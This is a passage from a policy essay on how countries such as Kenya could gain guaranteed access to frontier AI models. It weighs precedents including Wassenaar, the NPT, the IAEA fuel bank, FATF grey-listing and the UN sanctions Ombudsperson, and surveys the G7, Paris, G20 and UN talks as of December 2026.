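No public scheme followed. The exemptions of 26 June went to American organisations, and the controls ended four days later. In July, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) still referred only to a "reported" American-led programme.

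American arms exports show how a club like this works over time. For a long time, Canadian companies could buy many US military goods without a licence. In April 1999 the State Department withdrew much of that exemption because it suspected that goods were reaching forbidden buyers. It restored most of the exemption in 2001, after Canada tightened its own law.

Britain and Australia received a broad exemption of their own in September 2024. Congress had told the department to decide within 120 days whether their export controls were "comparable" to American ones. The department first decided that they were not, then reversed its decision four months later.

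Trusted status can therefore come with a stated test and a deadline. But the United States sets the test, decides who passes and can withdraw the exemption, as it did with Canada. An arrangement among trusted countries also does nothing for those outside it, and a country like Kenya has no military alliance or large arms industry to support its case for joining.

### A shared control list

COCOM, the West's Cold War export committee, eventually had 17 members, who agreed on a common list of controlled goods. Any member could veto an exception for a particular sale. COCOM closed in March 1994. Two years later, 33 governments, including Russia's, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement in its place.

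The Wassenaar Arrangement now has 42 members. They publish common lists of arms and of civilian goods with military uses, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and no member can veto another's sales. The arrangement is not a treaty, so a listing has legal force in a member country only when that country writes it into national law.

An AI entry might cover any model that can complete a specified network attack without human help. American, French and South Korean developers would then face the same published threshold. Such a list could do well on two of the conditions for a non-arbitrary restriction, having a stated standard and treating similar models alike. But it would not give the Nairobi bank a right to a licence, or a hearing if a member refused it one.

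In December 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added systems for producing and operating "intrusion software" to its export-control list. Security researchers protested that the wording also covered ordinary defensive work, such as telling a foreign company about a flaw in its product. The members exempted that work in 2017, but the American version of the controls took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry. By comparison, a downloadable model caught up with Mythos 5 in about five months.

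Agreement has since become harder. Changes to the lists need consensus, so Russia can block any of them, and Western officials say it has blocked many since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. China is not a member, though its open models would be a main subject of any entry on AI.

Several governments have responded by adopting the blocked controls separately. In September 2024, BIS introduced controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, and exempted countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Britain, Japan and France were among the countries that had begun adopting them. A country can qualify by passing a similar law, which is a clearer route than the one the Diffusion Rule offered Portugal.

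This route offers less to most developing countries. South Africa is the only African member of Wassenaar. Applicants need effective export controls and the consent of every existing member. Governments that mainly buy technology have little part in writing the lists.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, goes further than a control list because states that accept its restrictions get something in return. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Under Article IV, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties agreed to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

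*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), written for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, adapts this bargain to AI. Binding international rules would cover only loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply to models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 computational operations that also show abilities well beyond earlier ones. Rules for everything else would stay voluntary or national.

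Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject even these narrow rules if the leaders seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them", so the same agreement must also cover access. The rules would depend on what a model can do, not who built it, so that rivals could accept them. Both main rivals are at least familiar with the lower threshold from the Diffusion Rule and China's October draft.

However, Stauffacher proposes only limited help with access: support for adapting open models, shared regional computing centres, and development-bank funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. These would be useful to the Nairobi bank, but they would not restore a closed model that a government had switched off or give the bank's security team a tool as good as Mythos.

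Stauffacher also treats the nuclear treaty as a warning, because many developing countries think they never properly received the access it promised. Part of their complaint is that the treaty fixed a hierarchy. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that tested a device before 1967, so other countries cannot join that group however well they behave. Kumar objects to ranking countries by their access to chips for the same reason.

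Exporting countries then narrowed the promise. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, they formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets export conditions that are not in the treaty. India never joined the treaty, which it called discriminatory, but in 2008 the group exempted it from a central condition after the United States lobbied for it. Poorer countries that had kept the rules for decades could reasonably conclude that size and strategic value mattered more than following the rules.

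The record includes some success. The United Arab Emirates gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, signed an agreement with the United States in 2009, and now gets about a quarter of its electricity from four reactors built by South Korea. It later secured its AI campus through a similar deal. But the Emirates is rich, and it negotiated both deals directly with the United States.

A capability threshold would avoid the worst feature of the treaty, because any country could cross it and would then take on the same duties as the other countries above it, though in practice only a few could afford to cross it.

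### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

A country with reactors but no enrichment plant depends on foreign fuel, much as the Nairobi bank depends on a foreign developer's servers. To reduce the risk this creates, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The reserve holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to fill the core of one typical large reactor. Donors gave about $150 million to set it up and run it, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit.

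The IAEA settled the terms in advance. A member state can apply if:

- its supply of fuel for a power reactor has failed for reasons that are not technical or commercial;
- it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government;
- it has a comprehensive inspection agreement in force, and inspectors have found no diversion of its declared material.

The agency's director general decides whether the state qualifies, and the state pays the market price in advance. It keeps its right to enrich uranium, which some developing countries had feared they would have to give up in return.

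This is probably the best existing model of guaranteed access to a sensitive technology. The criteria are public, and an international official makes the decision instead of the supplier that caused the problem. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative made its offer in 2006, and the first uranium didn't arrive until October 2019.

No country appears to have drawn on the reserve since. The lack of withdrawals doesn't show whether the reserve reassures customers and discourages suppliers from cutting them off, or whether the commercial market simply works well enough.

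An AI version could hold a good model and enough chips to run it in a neutral country, for customers who lose their service through a foreign government's order. At $30,000 per processor and 64 processors for each copy of Kimi K3, the fuel bank's budget would buy:

$150 million ÷ $30,000 = 5,000 processors

5,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 78 copies

That leaves out buildings, electricity and staff, but it might be enough to keep essential services running in several small countries. Donors would have to keep paying, because models soon become outdated and chips wear out, whereas uranium lasts indefinitely. The reserve would also have to be running before access is cut off, because an automated bank service would stop at once without its model, while a reactor can operate for a year or more between refuellings.

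An open model would be the easiest to keep in the reserve. For a closed model, the developer would have to deposit the weights abroad before any crisis, and the US government could forbid the deposit or attach conditions to its use. The reserve would therefore probably hold a model weaker than the service it replaced, though adequate for loan summaries.

### Sharing benefits without sharing weights

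*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things a leading state could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips and data; access to finished systems; and money from company profits or taxes. The paper came mainly from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute.

These differ most in whether the giver can take them back. API access is the easiest to withdraw, so it is the safest option for the United States to offer but the least reassuring for Kenya. Money avoids this problem, but it is of little use if nobody will sell Kenya the model.

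The report by Dennis and colleagues also gives five reasons for caution. Sharing may be unnecessary if ordinary trade spreads AI quickly, and governments may never agree on it. Sharing may also put dangerous abilities in more hands, conflict with the leading states' other goals, or give those states a way to coerce the recipients.

The last risk is that the supplier could add demands beyond the safety rules, such as a vote at the UN or a ban on Chinese equipment. Making access depend on the safety rules gives a country a reason to follow them, which attracts a leading state to the bargain, but it also gives the supplier leverage to ask for more. A treaty could limit such demands by listing the permitted conditions and leaving an outside body to decide whether a country had met them.

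### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country's regulators made developers follow agreed safety standards. Members would not import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, or sell those countries specialised AI chips.

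One advantage of certification is that countries know what they must do to qualify. Kenya, for example, has no frontier developer to regulate, so it might pass easily by showing that it could track advanced chips and investigate misuse. However, the proposal mainly sets out penalties for uncertified countries. To guarantee fair access, it would also need to bar members from refusing a certified country without giving reasons.

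One model for the proposal is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. It places countries with weak controls on a public "grey list", with a plan for getting off it. Listing has pushed countries to reform. Nigeria and South Africa, for example, were listed in February 2023, reformed their systems, and left the list in October 2025.

It is also expensive for those under it. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a study for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that gray-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Most listed countries are developing ones, and South Africa is the only African member of the task force, though others take part through regional bodies. Kenya joined the list in February 2024, so the Nairobi bank has already seen how a poor grade can harm a whole country's companies.

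Certifying whole countries would also ignore differences between companies within them. A careful bank in an uncertified country would lose access because of its government's failings, while a careless one in a certified country would keep it. Exceptions for individual companies would help, but someone would have to review their applications.

### A reviewer for people who are refused

In October 2001, a UN Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda. The European Union then froze his assets without showing him the evidence. In 2008, the EU's highest court annulled the freeze because he had had no chance to answer the accusations, but left the freeze in place for three months so that officials could correct the procedure. They sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons for his listing and kept the freeze, and the European courts ruled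 against them again.

The UN required European governments to freeze assets, but their own courts would no longer let them do it this way. In December 2009, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list, and in 2011 it gave the office real power.

The Ombudsperson spends about four months gathering information from governments, then two months questioning the applicant and writing a report. If the report recommends removal, the name comes off the list after 60 days unless all 15 members of the committee agree to keep it or one member refers the case to the full Security Council. The American Entity List works the opposite way, requiring a unanimous vote to remove a name.

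By the early 2020s, more than 80 cases had completed the Ombudsperson process, and about seven in ten applicants had succeeded. Roughly 60 people and nearly 30 organisations had come off the list, and the committee had not overturned any recommendation to remove a name. Kadi came off the list in October 2012, eleven years after he was added.

These figures suggest that a hearing by someone outside the committee changed many decisions that the committee would otherwise have left alone. They do not show that 70 percent of all listings were mistaken, because people with good cases are more likely to apply, and some may have been dangerous once but no longer were.

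The office also has serious weaknesses. It covers only the sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and people under most other UN sanctions have a much weaker procedure. Governments can decline to show it secret evidence. The post was empty for almost a year in 2017 and 2018, and one Ombudsperson, Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, resigned in 2021 over the office's lack of independence.

An AI ombudsperson could let a bank, a university or a government ask why it had been refused. The existing timetable would be far too slow for an order like the one in June:

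4 + 2 + 2 = 8 months

A downloadable model might have matched the restricted one three months before then. Urgent restrictions would need a standing panel whose members have security clearances and must decide within days. The slower process would suit restrictions that last for years, such as a country's place on a licensing list or a rule that excludes a company because of its owners.

### Why would a leading state agree?

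Dennis and colleagues suggest that sharing access could win the leading state partners who help enforce export controls, encourage other countries to follow safety rules, and open new markets for its companies. Macron's argument is a version of the point about markets. If buyers expect another cut-off, American companies must lower their prices or lose some sales. A credible promise of continued access would reduce the discount they have to offer.

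A promise of fair access would be hard to make credible. The United States does not even accept that a WTO panel can judge its security claims. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected global governance of AI by international bodies. Countries can also withdraw from treaties. A party can leave the NPT on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and a government that believed a model was dangerous would want to act faster than that.

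Kadi's case suggests that powerful states accept review when they need other countries' cooperation. The Security Council accepted it partly because its sanctions depended on European banks and courts. US chip controls also depend on other countries, since a Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines and a Taiwanese one makes most of the best AI chips. If the Netherlands or Taiwan insisted on a right of appeal, the US government would have a reason to take the demand seriously. But it can cut off remote access to a model just by sending a letter to an American developer, so allies have far less leverage over that kind of access, which the Nairobi bank uses.

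A trusted-partner scheme is the easiest of these designs for the US government to accept because it leaves access decisions with that government and rewards countries that already cooperate. An outside reviewer would be the hardest for it to accept, but would help customers without powerful allies the most.

Leading states might more readily agree to a narrower promise. They could give existing foreign customers 90 days' notice before restricting access, unless they identified an urgent danger, and limit any immediate order to the abilities that prompted it. The November rule on renting chips already gives data centres 90 days to get a licence. A notice period would not guarantee anyone access to the next model, but it would give a bank time to move its work to another supplier.

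China has different reasons to agree. It gains influence when other countries build on its open models, and it gives up little by promising access in general terms while its developers want to publish those models anyway. It would give up more by promising to keep publishing even if one of them proved as dangerous as Mythos, and its October draft would not prevent it from stopping.

### What can poorer countries offer or withhold?

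Supplies are the most obvious source of leverage, but very few countries have the right ones. In October 2025, China announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The next month, as part of a wider truce, the United States suspended for one year a new rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines over 70 percent of the world's cobalt, tried something similar. It halted cobalt exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas. Prices rose sharply, but cobalt goes mostly into batteries and alloys, so threatening to withhold it would put little pressure on an AI developer. Halting exports would also deprive the Congo of income it badly needs.

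Offering to help with enforcement is more promising. American officials cannot watch every warehouse in Southeast Asia, so they need local customs officers to find diverted chips. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports and onward shipments of American AI chips in July 2025, but BIS still included it among the five high-risk countries in its November 2026 rule. Malaysia might have done better to get a written promise of easier access first.

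Countries can also offer sites and electricity for data centres, as Kenya is doing. A host government could require part of the computing power to stay available to local hospitals and banks even if a foreign government ordered otherwise. An American operator might be unable to accept that condition, but the host would at least learn from its answer how secure the service was.

Finally, poorer countries can refuse to sign. Malawi's signature matters less to a treaty on dangerous AI than those of the United States and China, which have the frontier developers. Stauffacher's argument is stronger for poorer countries as a group. Rules against misuse work badly if dozens of countries will not investigate attackers or report incidents, and a treaty that only rich countries support will look like a cartel. To use this leverage, developing countries would have to hold out together, which is difficult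 when a leading state can offer one of them a private deal.

### The state of talks in December 2026

The texts governments have agreed on this year deal much more with safety than with access. At Evian, G7 leaders adopted nine joint statements, none devoted to AI. Their *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asked finance ministers and cyber experts to study the risks and opportunities of frontier models. It also called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage about energy and other commodities.

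In closing remarks at the summit, Macron promised further work on a "platform" where democracies would set common standards for frontier models (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). G7 digital ministers discussed the subject online on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the chair's statement called for sharing information about risks and incidents and mentioned a dedicated high-level group as an option. The account does not mention a trusted-partner scheme.

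On 9 November, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a declaration in support of Macron's Paris Call. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) opens with the aim of AI that is "widely available to all". The first two of its three commitments concern evaluating models and holding developers accountable. The signatories also want test results to be easier for countries in different regions to obtain. This would help a government judge a restriction on a model but would not give it access to the model. Neither the United States nor China was among the first to sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the call lacks enforcement power.

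Britain's plan could have a wider membership, because Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and the G20 includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for a "Manchester Compact": human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and public confidence that AI does good. The fourth aim comes closest to addressing access, but it includes only keeping AI away from "bad actors", with no guarantee of access for anyone else. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

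The UN has the widest membership of all. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts, and scheduled sessions of the Dialogue for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Stauffacher wants governments to use the Dialogue to negotiate the exchange of access for obligations. But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot order developers or governments to do anything.

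China first proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025. By June 2026, Stan reports, its top diplomat was saying that China was speeding up the work. The commerce ministry has promised easier terms for some exports between members. This is the clearest link so far between joining an AI body and getting the technology, but the promise comes from only one supplier and is attached to a document still in draft.

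| Initiative | Position in early December 2026 | What it offers on access |
|---|---|---|
| G7 trusted partners | Discussed in June, no published scheme | Possible exemptions for chosen countries or companies |
| Paris declaration | Signed in November, open to others | Wide availability as an aim, and shared test results |
| Manchester Compact | Planned for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | No promise of access to models |
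| UN Global Dialogue | A forum with annual sessions | Discussion of gaps in AI capacity and of open models |
| China's world AI organisation | China is setting it up | Easier terms for some exports between members |

Developing countries are represented at the UN and have an invitation from China, but they have less of a role in the talks among America's allies. Kenya, Brazil, Egypt, India and South Korea took part in the G7 ministers' meeting in October, but only in the session on protecting young people online. The G7 and the OECD discussed AI security without them.
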